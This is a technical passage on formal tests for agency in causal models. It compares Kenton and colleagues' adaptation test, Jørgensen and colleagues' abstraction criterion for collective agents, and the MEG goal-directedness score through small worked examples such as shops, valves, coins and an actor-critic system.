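Kenton's group also describe a graph in which the test finds only one of two agents, because the other can affect its own utility only by changing how the first behaves. Suppose, for example, that a teacher sets exams and cares only about how much a student learns. The student learns by studying, not from the exam itself. The student can't see the exam in advance but knows what kind this teacher usually sets. Passing gives the student 10 units of utility, and studying takes away 3.

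| Usual exam | Chance of passing with study | Chance of passing without | Value of studying | Value of not studying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.90 | 0.20 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| Easy | 0.95 | 0.90 | 6.5 | 9.0 |

The student therefore studies only if the teacher's exams are usually hard, which gives the teacher a reason to set hard ones. But when Algorithm 1 tests the teacher's policy, it holds the student's study habits fixed. The exam then has no effect on what the student learns, so the teacher has no reason to prefer one kind of exam. The test finds the student and labels both the exam and the learning as chance variables.

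Kenton and colleagues note that this agent's policy influences its utility through the other agent's policy. They assume that agents don't use this route, and leave open which real agents learn to use it. If each of two agents affected only the other's utility, like neighbours who water each other's plants when one is away, the test would find neither.

This failure can occur when one agent contains others. A firm's owners might steer it only by choosing how to calculate the departments' bonuses. If the departments' policies are held fixed, changing the bonus rule affects profit only through the cost of the bonuses, so the test would miss the owners' main reason for choosing the rule.

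In an appendix, Jørgensen and colleagues describe a kind of reasoning that would let the test detect the teacher. An agent with first mover rationality chooses on the assumption that other agents will adapt to its choice. If such a teacher started wanting students to learn less, the teacher would switch to easy exams even while an experimenter secretly held the students' habits fixed. The teacher's policy would then respond to the rule for utility, so the test would find two agents. The number of agents the test finds can therefore depend on how the agents reason about one another.

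### Can memory tell partners apart?

Kenton and colleagues suggest that a future version of Algorithm 2 might use sufficient recall to separate agents that share a utility. An agent has sufficient recall if the arrows between its own policies form no loop. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) explains that, under this condition, one can always choose an optimal rule for a decision without knowing which rules governed earlier decisions.

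The assistance game does contain a loop. What the robot should do when the human points at the kettle depends on when the human usually points at it, and whether pointing is worthwhile depends on how the robot usually responds. If the human and the robot were one agent, that agent would lack sufficient recall, which is a reason to divide it. But requiring sufficient recall doesn't by itself determine where to divide it. Four agents with one decision each would also meet the requirement, because a single decision can't form a loop with itself.

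A more serious problem is that one person's decisions can also form a loop. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) describes a player called Bob in a game of matching pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails and one wins if the choices match. Bob has to submit his move in advance and confirm it on the day, and he loses automatically if the two moves differ. By game day he has forgotten what he submitted. The best policy for each move depends on his policy for the other, so the two policies form a loop, and the proposed repair would count Bob as two agents.

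Bob has the same difficulty as a team. If he tosses a coin for each move, the moves disagree half the time. He can avoid this by tossing one coin before the game and using the result for both moves, just as teammates can agree on a plan before they separate. Fox and colleagues treat a team with imperfect communication as a case of imperfect recall, and use the same formalism for both. Two teammates could face the same decisions as Bob, with the same information and utility. Their mechanised graph would be identical to his, so no rule that uses only the graph could count one agent in his case and two in theirs.

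The repair could also break up an artificial agent, such as a robot that has no memory and sees only part of its surroundings. What the robot should do now depends on where its earlier policy is likely to have taken it, and what it should have done earlier depends on what it will do now. Because its policies at different times form a loop, the repair could divide the robot into a series of short-lived agents.

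If the human told the robot exactly what they wanted, and each could always see and remember what both had seen and done, there would be no loop, and the two would remain merged as one agent. Sufficient recall therefore separates decisions by the information available for each. That information often differs between two people, but it can also differ for one person from one day to the next.

### Common variables, not common bodies

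Algorithm 2 groups decisions that respond to the same utility variable, whether or not the same person or machine makes them. It can therefore group two people in different cities as one agent if they share a goal, or split one shopkeeper into two agents if some of the shopkeeper's decisions serve one goal and the rest serve another.

The test can count two agents with opposite goals as one, so "shared goal" isn't quite the right description. In the earlier example of an owner who wants to keep the cheese from the mouse, one variable recorded whether the mouse got the cheese and another whether the owner still had it. If the mouse gets the cheese exactly when the owner loses it, either variable determines the other. Kenton and colleagues advise modellers to avoid this, because no value of one variable should logically exclude a value of another. A modeller who followed the advice would keep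 only one of the two variables. Both policies would then respond to that variable, in opposite directions, and the test would count the mouse and the owner as a single agent.

Jørgensen and colleagues give a similar example of two agents who care about the number of bicycles in the world, one wanting as many as possible and the other as few. To avoid having two logically connected utility variables, they define a utility as a function of the model's variables, not as a separate variable. Two agents can then care about the same variable and still have different utilities. Their definition of an agent applies to one policy at a time, so it never merges the mouse with the owner, but it doesn't group the shopkeeper's two decisions either. To group decisions, they compare the model with a simpler one in which a single policy replaces several.

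## When can several agents be treated as one?

Jørgensen and colleagues count a group as a collective agent if a valid simpler model represents its members as one agent. Their account, presented at a causality conference in April 2026, therefore had to define both what counts as an agent and what makes a simpler model valid. Many philosophers require more, such as shared intentions or members who think about each other's minds. This account requires only that treating the group as one goal-directed agent predicts what it does.

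### Agents by what standard?

The modeller chooses a utility and a rationality relation before asking whether something is an agent. The utility can be any function of the object-level variables. The rationality relation lists the acceptable policies for each setting of the other mechanisms. Under the best-response relation, for example, the acceptable policies are exactly those that maximise expected utility. A mechanism variable is an agent, relative to that utility and relation, if it takes an acceptable value in every setting.

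The mouse on the ice qualifies, relative to best response and a utility of 1 for cheese, if it always goes whichever way gives it the better chance of cheese. A mouse that always goes right out of habit doesn't qualify, even if right is currently the better choice.

A modeller can make anything count as an agent by choosing a suitable utility or rationality relation. Even the rock in the pipe is an agent if its utility is constant. Hammond and colleagues, who introduced rationality relations, point out that such a relation could even have agents act at random or minimise their expected utility. Calling something an agent therefore conveys little unless one also specifies the utility and the relation.

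A non-trivial agent's behaviour, given what it observes, must also differ between at least two settings of the other mechanisms, which excludes the rock. But this condition only requires the behaviour to vary, not the utility to explain the variation, so a mouse that follows the cheese also passes as a non-trivial agent with a constant utility. A stricter condition would require two settings with no acceptable policy in common. The mouse meets this condition if its utility is getting cheese, because only going right is acceptable in one setting and only going left in another, but nothing could meet it with a constant utility.

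### Two shops in one model

Suppose one shop sells bread and another sells milk. Each owner sets a high or low price to maximize their own shop's profit.

| Price | Bread profit | Milk profit |
|---|---|---|
| High | £40 | £70 |
| Low | £55 | £60 |

The baker chooses the low price and the milk seller the high one. A simpler model could have a single decision, which is a pair of prices, and a single outcome, which is total profit. To connect the two models, the modeller needs:

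- **A variable alignment**, which assigns to each simple variable the detailed variables it stands for. Here the decision stands for the two prices and the total for the two profits. No detailed variable can belong to two simple ones, but the modeller can drop some altogether.
- **Value mappings**, which translate what happens in one run. Profits of £55 and £70 become a total of £125.
- **Intervention mappings**, which translate settings of the mechanisms. The two profit columns become one rule giving the total for each pair of prices, such as £110 if both are high and £115 if both are low.

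The simple model is a mechanised abstraction of the detailed one if two routes lead to the same result. On one route, an experimenter changes the detailed model, lets the agents respond and translates the outcome into simple terms. On the other, the experimenter translates the change first and lets the simple model respond. In symbols,

P(τ(V)) in the detailed model under y = P(V*) in the simple model under ω(y),

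where y is the change to the detailed mechanisms, ω translates changes, τ translates values, and V and V* are the two sets of object-level variables. A model with several equilibria gives several probability distributions, and then the two sets of distributions have to be identical. The equation must hold when nobody changes anything and for every change that the intervention mappings cover.

If flour becomes more expensive, bread might bring in £45 at the high price and £30 at the low one. In the detailed model, the baker raises the price, and the total profit is £45 + £70 = £115. In the simple model, the largest possible total is also £115, with both prices high. The largest total always combines the largest bread profit with the largest milk profit, so the models agree for any other profits too, as long as the modeller settles ties the same way in both. The simple model is therefore valid,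 and its one policy is a best response with total profit as the utility, so the two shopkeepers are a collective agent.

In a strong mechanised abstraction, every setting of each mechanism in the simple model must also have a counterpart in the detailed model. The shops meet this requirement if the simple model allows only totals made up of a bread part and a milk part. Without the requirement, a modeller could leave all the intervention mappings undefined. The equation would then cover only the case where nobody intervenes, and the simple model could respond to changes in any way.

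Even the strong version leaves out some changes to the detailed model. The mappings translate changes to a whole group of mechanisms at once, so forcing the baker's price while leaving the milk seller free has no clear counterpart in the simpler model. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) describes a similar case with 99 voters, whom a simpler model replaces with the vote totals of three groups of 33. Running an advertisement means the same thing in both models, but it isn't clear what making the third voter vote yes would mean in the simpler one. This omission is reasonable for elections but more of a problem in a search for collective agents, because interfering with one member and watching the others is a natural way to find out whether they work together.

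The definition does treat the two shops as separate agents once one shop's prices affect the other's profit. Suppose cheaper bread would earn the milk seller more than it would cost the baker. The one-agent model then predicts that the baker will cut the price, but a baker who owns only the bread shop won't, so the model isn't valid.

### The actor and the critic as one agent

Proposition 17 justifies the one-agent graph of the actor-critic system that Kenton and colleagues drew. Let s₀ and s₁ be the chances of reaching the good state after action 0 and action 1, and let r₀ and r₁ be the chances of a reward in the bad state and in the good one. The critic's policy is to report the expected reward of each action:

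- action 0: r₀(1 − s₀) + r₁s₀
- action 1: r₀(1 − s₁) + r₁s₁

The actor takes action 1 if the critic's estimate for it is at least as high as the estimate for the other action. The simple model keeps the action, the state and the reward, and drops the critic's estimates and the two utilities. All the mappings leave values unchanged. The simple model's policy compares the two expected rewards directly.

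The proof substitutes the critic's formulas into the actor's rule. Both models then give the same action for every possible s₀, s₁, r₀ and r₁, and therefore the same distribution of states and rewards. They also agree when an experimenter fixes the action. Every setting of the simple model is also a setting of the detailed model, so the abstraction is strong. The chosen action always has the higher expected reward, so the policy is a best response with reward as its utility.

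This result doesn't cover interference with the critic. In the earlier numerical example, the expected rewards were 0.26 for action 0 and 0.66 for action 1. If somebody made the critic report 0.9 for action 0, the actor would switch to it, and the simple model has no mechanism to represent the change. An analyst who worries about tampering with the critic still needs the detailed model.

A modeller could also keep the critic and drop the actor. The critic's estimates then affect the state directly, because the model treats the actor's habit of following them as part of what determines the state. Accurate estimates always lead to the better action, so the critic's policy is a best response with reward as its utility. This model is also a strong abstraction, by the same substitution. The reward-seeking decision can therefore be the action in one valid model and the critic's estimate in another.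 When applied to the detailed model, however, the adaptation test gives neither the actor nor the critic reward as its utility.

### Can an agent emerge from parts that never adapt?

Proposition 16 is a first result for ruling out a collective agent. According to the proposition, a variable in a strong abstraction isn't a non-trivial agent if none of the detailed mechanisms behind it responds to any other mechanism and the value mapping for the variable's parents doesn't merge different values.

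The proof compares any two settings of the other mechanisms in the simple model. Because the abstraction is strong, each setting corresponds to some change in the detailed model. The mechanisms behind the variable are the same after both changes, so they respond to each observation in the same way. The mapping keeps different observations distinct, so the variable in the simple model also behaves the same way in both settings.

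The condition on parents is necessary because merging observations can make a fixed rule look adaptive. Suppose a thermostat turns the heater on below 18 degrees, but the simple model records only whether the room is below 20. When the model records "below 20", the heater is usually on in a cold month, when most of those temperatures are around 15, and usually off in a mild month, when most are around 19. The thermostat seems to have changed its response to "below 20", although its rule is the same.

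However, the proof overlooks variables that the simple model drops, and one of Kenton and colleagues' own examples contradicts the proposition. In it, a designer's blueprint determines what kind of thermometer the manufacturers make. The manufacturers follow every blueprint in the same way, so the thermometer's mechanism never responds to anything. If the modeller drops the blueprint, the thermometer has no parents, and the condition on parents holds automatically. But changing the temperature scale still changes the thermometer, because the designer adapts. The simple model is a strong abstraction if the intervention mapping covers only orders to make one kind of thermometer regardless of the blueprint. Both conditions then hold, yet the thermometer is a non-trivial agent. Requiring the modeller to keep all of the variable's parents from the detailed model would exclude this case.

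Even with that repair, the proposition wouldn't apply to a firm, because its departments adapt to other mechanisms. The first condition fails if even one member of the group is a non-trivial agent. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that results like this could help show that AI systems in a debate aren't colluding, but that would take a different theorem if the debaters adapt.

### Partners who can get stuck

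The adaptation test merges any two agents that share a utility, but abstraction doesn't always. Jørgensen and colleagues show this with the partners who can get stuck choosing 0, although each would do better if both chose 1.

If each partner plays a best response, both outcomes are equilibria, but a single agent making both choices would always choose 1 for both. The one-agent model isn't an abstraction of the partners because it has only one solution, while the two-agent model has two.

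With the same payoffs and choices, the partners do count as a collective agent if they use first mover rationality, which means that each chooses on the assumption that the other will adapt. Each then picks the option that could lead to the best outcome, so both choose 1. An experimenter could tell the two kinds of partner apart by secretly fixing one partner's choice at 0. The other partner would switch to 0 if it were a best responder but would keep choosing 1 if it were a first mover.

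First movers can still fail to coordinate when there is a tie. Suppose the payoffs change so that the partners succeed only if they choose differently, like two people passing each other in a corridor. Each expects the other to adapt, so both options look equally good, and the partners might choose the same one. A single agent controlling both partners would avoid this. The one-agent model is supposed to work for every payoff rule it contains, so the partners also need a shared way to settle ties.

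Game theorists call the original game Hi-Lo. Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, report that virtually all players in experiments choose the better option, although standard game theory gives them no reason to. Caring about each other wouldn't give them a reason either, because their payoffs are already identical. Gold and Colman argue that the reason comes from team reasoning, in which each player asks what the pair should do and then does their part.

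These experiments show that the abstraction test can reject a one-agent model that correctly predicts what people do every time. People who would follow a partner stuck on 0, but who otherwise always coordinate on 1, have the same two equilibria as before, so the one-agent model fails because of an equilibrium they never reach. A behavioural account of collective agency should arguably accept that model. The definition would then need to compare the equilibria that people actually reach, which requires a theory of how they select one.

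### Five countries and a thousand citizens

Jørgensen and colleagues also tried the idea on a simulation in which exact agreement between the models was too much to ask. They created five countries with between 99 and 412 citizens each, 1,000 in total. Every country votes on how much to pollute. If q is the country's own pollution and Q the world total, a citizen's utility is

aq − bq² − dQ²,

where a, b and d differ from citizen to citizen. Pollution at home brings a benefit that eventually tails off, and pollution anywhere does harm. The researchers then lowered the citizens' values of a by varying amounts, as a tax or a campaign might.

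The simple model has five agents, the countries, and assumes that each has a utility of the same form with its own coefficients A, B and D. In equilibrium, each country pollutes

q = α/2 − δQ,

where α = A/B and δ = D/B. The researchers estimated δ by changing preferences only in the other countries and measuring how q moved with Q. They then trained a neural network on 1,000 sets of changes to predict the countries' values of α, and tested it on 500 more. The network serves as the intervention mapping. Accepting a small mismatch makes this an approximate abstraction, a notion developed in *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019).

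They compared three voting rules. Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting, citizens report their preferences, payments make it worthwhile to be honest, and the country picks the level with the highest total utility. Under median voting, the median vote wins. Under random dictatorship, a lottery picks one citizen in each country, whose preferences then decide. The baseline always predicts the pollution levels from before the changes. The table gives the average absolute errors, added up over the five countries:

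| Voting rule | Error of the baseline | Error of the agent model | Agent model compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 1.254 | 0.062 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | 9.3% higher |

For scale, average values of a, b and d give a world total of about 8 before any changes.

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves result is a check on the method, because adding up the citizens' utilities gives a utility of exactly the assumed form. Each country is therefore an agent of the assumed kind, and a perfect mapping would have no error. The remaining error of 0.062 comes from the network's imperfect training. Median voting doesn't guarantee that a country is an agent of this kind. Each citizen's favourite level falls linearly as the world total rises, but at a different rate, so a different citizen can become the median voter.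 The agent model still predicts the outcome well.

It is tempting to read the low errors as evidence that countries with sensible voting rules have goals. But the equilibrium formula can be turned around:

α = 2(q + δQ).

For any levels the countries choose and any value of δ, this gives values of α that make those levels an equilibrium. Even if a country set its pollution by an arbitrary formula unrelated to what its citizens want, some mapping would fit it perfectly, as long as the same changes in preferences always led to the same levels. The error therefore depends on how easily a network can learn the mapping, and a low error doesn't by itself show that a country is pursuing anything.

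The experiment would be more informative if each country's α could depend only on its own citizens. The network receives the changes for all 1,000 citizens, so it can adjust one country's supposed preferences when only foreigners' preferences have changed. With the restriction, a country's reaction to foreigners would have to follow from its supposed utility and the world total. Jørgensen and colleagues do hold δ fixed, which they know is correct for Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting and treat as an empirical assumption for the other rules. They also acknowledge that the form of the countries' utility is a modelling choice that may not suit every voting rule.

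The random dictator's error is high because the network is given only the changes in preferences, not the winner of the lottery, so it can't predict the outcome of a particular vote. The error doesn't show that a country under a dictator lacks a goal, because once the lottery has picked someone, the country behaves exactly like an agent with that citizen's utility.

The baseline is also weak, because it assumes that changing people's preferences has no effect. A better baseline would be a second network that predicts pollution directly from those changes, without attributing goals to countries. If it did just as well, the supposed goals would add nothing to the prediction. Orseau and colleagues made this kind of comparison when they tested whether a system was better described as an agent or as a device.

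### How many boundaries are valid at once?

Every model is an abstraction of itself, so a detailed model with several agents remains valid even when a one-agent model is also valid. The number of valid models can grow quickly with the number of agents. If five shops don't affect each other's profits, a modeller can sort them into groups in 52 ways, from five separate agents to a single one. Each group acts like an agent that maximises its members' total profit, so all 52 models are strong abstractions of the five-agent model, and the definition doesn't rank them.

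Some of the valid collective agents have odd goals. Gold and Sugden (2006), in *Collective Intentions and Team Agency*, describe two people who share a resource such as a fishing ground. If both take a moderate amount, they get 3 each. If both take a lot, they get 2 each. If only one takes a lot, that person gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each does better by taking a lot, whatever the other does, so they end up with 2 each. Gold and Sugden deny that this is a joint action, because neither person intends for the two of them to exhaust the resource. They use the example against theories that seem to count every Nash equilibrium as a case of collective intention.

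Under the abstraction test, these two people can count as a collective agent. A single agent choosing both catches would also choose 2 each if it ranked that highest, an unequal split next and 3 each lowest. If an experimenter swapped the effects of the two catches, both the people and the single agent would swap their choices, which makes the agent non-trivial. A simple model containing only the original and swapped arrangements is a strong abstraction, because the intervention mapping can leave out all the others. Jørgensen and colleagues allow any function of the variables as a utility, including one that is higher when both people are worse off. Requiring the utility to be the sum of the members' payoffs would exclude this agent, because an agent maximizing that sum would choose 3 each.

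Loose intervention mappings are an older problem. Beckers and Halpern give an example that can be pictured as two models of a pair of lamps. In one model the second lamp copies the first, and in the other the lamps are independent. If the mapping translates "set the first lamp" in one model as "set both lamps the same way" in the other, each model counts as a simplification of the other under an earlier definition. Beckers and Halpern therefore derived the intervention mapping from the value mapping, so that the modeller couldn't choose the two separately. Jørgensen's group rule out this translation with the variable alignment, because a change to one lamp can only become a change to the matching lamp. They otherwise leave the mapping free and say that any further restrictions should come from the context.

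Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, any neural network can be matched to any algorithm if the mapping between them is free enough. In one experiment, they perfectly matched untrained, randomly initialised language models to an algorithm for working out who receives something in a sentence. Allowing only linear mappings avoids this problem, but assumes that networks store information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) considers allowing only variables that are natural in some sense, which would require a theory of naturalness. The theorem doesn't apply directly to collective agents, because the mapping used for them is of a different kind, but the reversed pollution formula is a small example of the same problem.

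Restricting the mappings wouldn't settle the case of the two shops, though. Those mappings only add up profits, and the collective goal is the sum of the members' goals, yet the baker and the milk seller may never have met. A definition could exclude them by requiring each member to respond when an experimenter forces another member's choice. But a single shopkeeper who sold both products would fail that test too, because forcing the price of bread gives the shopkeeper no reason to change the price of milk.

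## Where do the two tests disagree about parts and wholes?

MEG measures how much better a goal predicts behaviour than random choice does, for one decision or for several together. The baker and the milk seller each choose between two prices and always pick the more profitable one, so each gets the maximum score for a two-way decision, log 2 or 0.69 nats. As a pair with total profit as the goal, they score 1.39 nats, because MacDermott and colleagues add up the evidence over all the decisions. An analyst who drew the agent boundary around the highest-scoring set would therefore merge the two, and would also include every other competent shopkeeper in the country, since each one raises the score. The adaptation test finds two separate agents if each shopkeeper cares only about their own shop.

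Dividing each score by its maximum removes this advantage of size, but a group's weakest member then lowers the group's score. Suppose a mouse makes two choices, each worth one piece of cheese, and gets the first right every time and the second 80% of the time. The first choice alone scores 0.69, its maximum. Scored together, the two choices must share one rationality parameter, and the best fit predicts 90% success on each. They score 0.74 out of a possible 1.39, so the analyst would leave the second choice out of the agent.

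MacDermott and colleagues don't propose either rule or work through an example with several possible agents. But their definition is precise enough to calculate the scores in small cases, and the adaptation test often gives a different answer.

### An idle coin

A fair coin lands on a table. A clerk looks at it, lays a second coin beside it, and earns £1 if the two match. The clerk always makes them match. With matching as the goal, the scores are:

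- **The clerk alone: 0.69.** For each way the first coin can land, only one choice is best, and the clerk always makes it.
- **The coin alone: 0.** The clerk copies whatever it shows, so the two match however it lands, and the goal predicts nothing better than a random toss.
- **Both together: 0.69.** Someone who supposed that the pair wanted a match would expect the first coin to land either way equally often and the second to match it. Each result that occurs then has a probability of ½, compared with ¼ if both coins were random, and log 2 is 0.69.

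The clerk and the coin together have the same MEG score as the clerk alone, so MEG gives no reason to leave the coin out. An analyst could prefer the smallest set that reaches a given score, which here would be the clerk.

That preference would also exclude a partner who shares the clerk's goal. Suppose a colleague picks the side of the first coin and wants a match as much as the clerk does. The colleague picks at random only because the clerk reliably copies the choice. The behaviour is the same as before, so all three scores are too. Unlike the coin, though, the colleague would adapt to a different clerk. If the clerk laid heads every time, the colleague would start choosing heads, while the coin would still land tails half the time.

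The adaptation test includes this experiment, because Algorithm 1 tries every rule for the clerk while checking whether the first coin responds. With the clerk stuck on heads, the experimenter changes the prize so that a mismatch pays. The colleague switches to tails, but the coin does not respond. The test therefore labels the coin a chance variable and the colleague's choice a decision. It assigns the colleague's and clerk's choices to the same agent because they share a utility.

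### Two open valves

Two pipes feed a tank, each with its own valve, and water flows if at least one valve is open. Both valves are always open. With one valve open, the other makes no difference to the flow, so each scores 0.

The pair scores higher. If the valves are set independently, the most random way to guarantee water is to keep one open and toss a coin for the other. This gives "both open" a probability of ½ instead of ¼, so the pair scores at least 0.69.

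A slightly less reliable arrangement predicts "both open" better. The most random way to get water about 95% of the time is to open each valve independently with probability 0.78. Both are then open with probability 0.61, and log(0.61/0.25) is 0.89. At any higher reliability, the most random arrangement opens one valve more often than the other and predicts "both open" less well, so the pair's score is 0.89.

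If whoever controls the second valve can see the first, the score drops to log(4/3), or about 0.29, even though both valves are in the same positions. A team with that information could get water while using all three working combinations equally often, so finding both valves open is weaker evidence that anybody wants water.

In this example MEG finds a goal in the whole and none in either part. The adaptation test starts from the parts. We shut the second valve, then refit the first valve's handle so that it works backwards. A controller who wants water turns the handle the other way. The same happens at the second valve when the first is shut, so terminal edges run from the flow to both policies and the test finds one agent with two decisions. If the valves have rusted open, neither policy changes when its handle is reversed, and the test finds no agent. MEG is 0.89 for the pair whether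 the valves are controlled or rusted open, unless the modeller already knows that a rusted valve has only one option.

### When MEG is the stricter test

The partners who can get stuck show the reverse pattern. They receive 2 if both choose 1, 1 if both choose 0, and nothing if they differ. If both choose 1, each scores 0.69 alone and the pair scores 1.39. If both are stuck on 0, each still scores 0.69 alone, because a partner who switched alone would receive nothing.

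The stuck pair, however, scores only 0.31 when the payoff is used as its utility. Its average payoff is 1, and the most random pair with that average picks option 1 two times in three, while the stuck partners pick option 0. The best available prediction gives each partner only a 58% chance of choosing 0.

The adaptation test merges the partners in both cases, because it changes one policy while holding the other fixed. MEG's group score allows for both choices changing at once, as they could if one agent made them, so it comes closer to the abstraction test of Jørgensen and colleagues, which also doesn't treat best-responding partners as one agent. But this holds only if the analyst specifies the utility. If the payoff is only a target variable, a utility function that ranks a payoff of 1 above a payoff of 2 explains the stuck pair perfectly, and the score rises back to 1.39.

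### An actor with a perfect critic

In the actor-critic example, the critic correctly estimated the expected reward of the two actions at 0.26 and 0.66. MEG can't be used here to determine whether the actor wants a high estimate or a high reward. For a single decision, MEG's predictions depend only on the expected utility of each option, which is 0.26 or 0.66 under both goals, so the two goals always get the same score. That score is 0.69 if the actor always takes the better action and 0.19 if it does so 80% of the time. Adding more actions would not distinguish the goals, as long as the critic is right about all of them.

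The adaptation test distinguishes the two goals because the actor does not adapt when the actions' effects are swapped, as long as the critic's estimates stay fixed.

Comparing scores between components can tell us little, as the critic's score shows. Suppose the critic reports each estimate to two decimal places, from 0 to 1, which gives it 101 options per action. Its own utility penalises errors only about the action the actor takes, so only one of its two estimates has to be right. It scores log 101, or 4.62 nats. That is nearly seven times the actor's score, mostly because the critic has more options to choose from.

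The critic scores 0 for the reward, because its output cannot change the reward while the actor's policy is held fixed. The actor and critic together score 0.69, the same as the actor alone. MEG therefore gives the critic the same scores as the idle coin, although the actor would have had no basis for choosing an action without the critic.

### The rock and the frozen policy

The rock that happens to block a pipe scored the maximum of 1.10 nats when it had three possible sizes in the model. A frozen policy can also reach the maximum. The bandit algorithm learned to choose option A, which pays out 80% of the time, over option B, which pays out 30% of the time. It scores 0.69 for reward whether or not it can still learn. The adaptation test rejects the rock and generally rejects frozen policies, because neither responds when its effects change.

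Which verdict is more useful depends on what the analyst needs to predict. Someone playing Go against a frozen program should assume that it wants to win, because that assumption predicts its strong moves in new positions better than any rule the opponent could write down. If the organisers changed the rules so that the player with less territory won, the same assumption would fail badly, because the program would go on surrounding territory. MEG's high score doesn't reflect this failure because it comes from games under the old rules.

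MEG's result is harder to defend for the rock. We can predict everything the rock will do from its medium size, so the goal of blocking the pipe adds nothing. MEG still gives the rock the maximum score because it compares the goal only with random choice.

### Would interventions bring the tests together?

MacDermott and colleagues suggest that running MEG on interventional distributions might make it reliable outside the situations the system normally meets. They leave the details open. A natural way to do it is to add a variable E for the version of the world, let the system's choice depend on E, and require a single utility and a single rationality parameter to predict its behaviour in every version:

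π*(choice | E) ∝ exp(β × expected utility of that choice in version E).

MEG needs a single β to distinguish the frozen bandit from one that relearns. If the analyst scores the frozen bandit separately before and after somebody swaps the payouts, it gets 0.69 both times. After the swap it reliably picks the worse option, but MEG scores consistent failure as highly as consistent success. When one β has to cover both versions, weighted equally, the frozen bandit picks the better option half the time and scores 0. A bandit that relearns after the swap still scores 0.69.

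The same method can tell whether the actor's goal is the critic's estimate or the reward. If the experimenter swaps the actions' effects in half the runs and holds the critic fixed, the actor scores 0.69 for the estimate and 0 for the reward. If the critic can relearn, the actor follows it and scores 0.69 for both. These scores fit the detailed and coarse graphs that Kenton and colleagues drew.

The rock's score also falls, but the size of the drop depends on how much weight each intervention gets. If three pipes of different widths are equally common, the rock fits a third of the time, as a random size would, and scores 0. If the original pipe makes up 90% of the cases and each of the others 5%, the rock scores 0.70. MacDermott and colleagues give no rule for choosing the weights. The adaptation test needs no weights because a single response is enough to establish an arrow.

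The score also depends on which interventions the analyst includes. Shutting the second valve half the time raises the first valve's score from 0 to 0.35. But a valve that has rusted open scores the same 0.35 as one with an attentive controller, because open is the right setting in every version. The analyst can distinguish the two only by reversing the handle.

Even with interventions, MEG doesn't exclude the idle coin from the group. If matches are rewarded in half the runs and mismatches in the other half, a clerk who adapts scores 0.69, and so do the clerk and the coin together. The lack of experiments therefore doesn't fully explain why the tests disagree about the coin. They also disagree because MEG scores a set of decisions without measuring what each member contributes. To exclude the coin, the analyst has to fix the clerk's rule at something else, such as always heads, and score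 the coin by itself. The coin then gets 0 and the willing colleague gets 0.69. This procedure runs the adaptation test's experiments but reports a number instead of a yes or no.

### Why the old recordings aren't enough

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that it can be impossible to predict from existing data how a system would behave in the other versions of the world, even if the system chooses optimally and fully understands the effects of its actions in its usual environment. Where such prediction is possible, it would take much less work than testing the system in those versions.

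In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments. The first leads to a good outcome for 40% of patients and the second for 60%. Blood pressure also affects the outcome. The question is which treatment the system would favour for patients who take another drug that fixes their blood pressure at the healthier level. Bellot and colleagues give two causal models that produce identical data about blood pressure and outcomes under both treatments. With the new drug, the good outcome has these probabilities:

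| Model the AI might hold | First treatment | Second treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Model 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

An AI that held the first model would stay with the second treatment, and one that held the second model would switch. Both would behave identically until the drug arrived, so they would have the same MEG score for patients' health. We know the AI's goal and competence here, but we can't tell from the recordings what it believes.

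In this setting, an observer can sometimes rule out the first treatment from the data. They add the chance that a patient on the second treatment has healthy blood pressure and a good outcome to the chance that a patient on the first has healthy blood pressure and a bad outcome. A sum above 1 rules out the first treatment. In the example, the sum is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, so the observer can't rule it out. The sum can exceed 1 only if healthy blood pressure was already common, meaning that the intervention creates a situation the system has often met.

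Results on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour, are more encouraging about new experiments. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes ambiguity that well-chosen environments can remove from ambiguity that remains whatever an observer does, such as the scale of the rewards. That scale does not affect MEG. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that two suitably different environments are enough to identify the reward up to a constant if the agent favours better options but chooses with some randomness, as in MEG's predictions.

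These theorems assume that whoever acts in the second environment is pursuing the same reward as in the first. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) allows for two experts in two environments, or for one expert who adapts as a single environment changes. A frozen policy is neither kind of expert once the environment changes. The theorems can help identify the reward an adaptive system is pursuing, but they assume the adaptation that the other test is meant to detect.

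Arghal and colleagues doubt that the assumptions behind such results hold for language-model agents, particularly that an agent maximises utility and generalises perfectly to new environments. Their own experiments partly resemble an interventional test. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, navigate grids, and then reflected, rotated or transposed each grid or swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes significantly affected its performance, which is evidence against it having merely learned to head in one direction. But the model could see the new grid each time, and moves such as "left" still had the same effect. An experiment closer to the adaptation test would change what the moves do.

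### Two mice and one piece of cheese

Rajcic and Søgaard think groups pose a more fundamental problem, because mutual influence between agents makes it computationally intractable to model their goal-directedness. In their example, two mice are looking for the same cheese. Each can smell it and observe the other's decision, and they decide simultaneously. The graph of this situation contains loops, so the joint probability no longer factors into one conditional probability per variable.

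The loop comes from the description of the example. A mouse can't observe a decision that the other mouse is making at the same moment. If the moves are simultaneous, there is no arrow between them, and if one mouse goes first, there is one arrow. If the mice keep watching each other, each move depends on the moves before it, and a graph with separate variables for each step has no loop either.

The two policies can depend on each other in a loop, which a mechanised causal graph allows. Jørgensen and colleagues work through a small game in which two people choose between opera and football. The first gets 2 if both go to the opera and 1 if both go to football. The second gets 1 if both go to the opera and 2 if both go to football. Both get nothing if they go to different places. Each person's policy depends on the other's, and the equations have three solutions: both choose opera, both choose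 football, or each chooses their favourite with probability 2/3.

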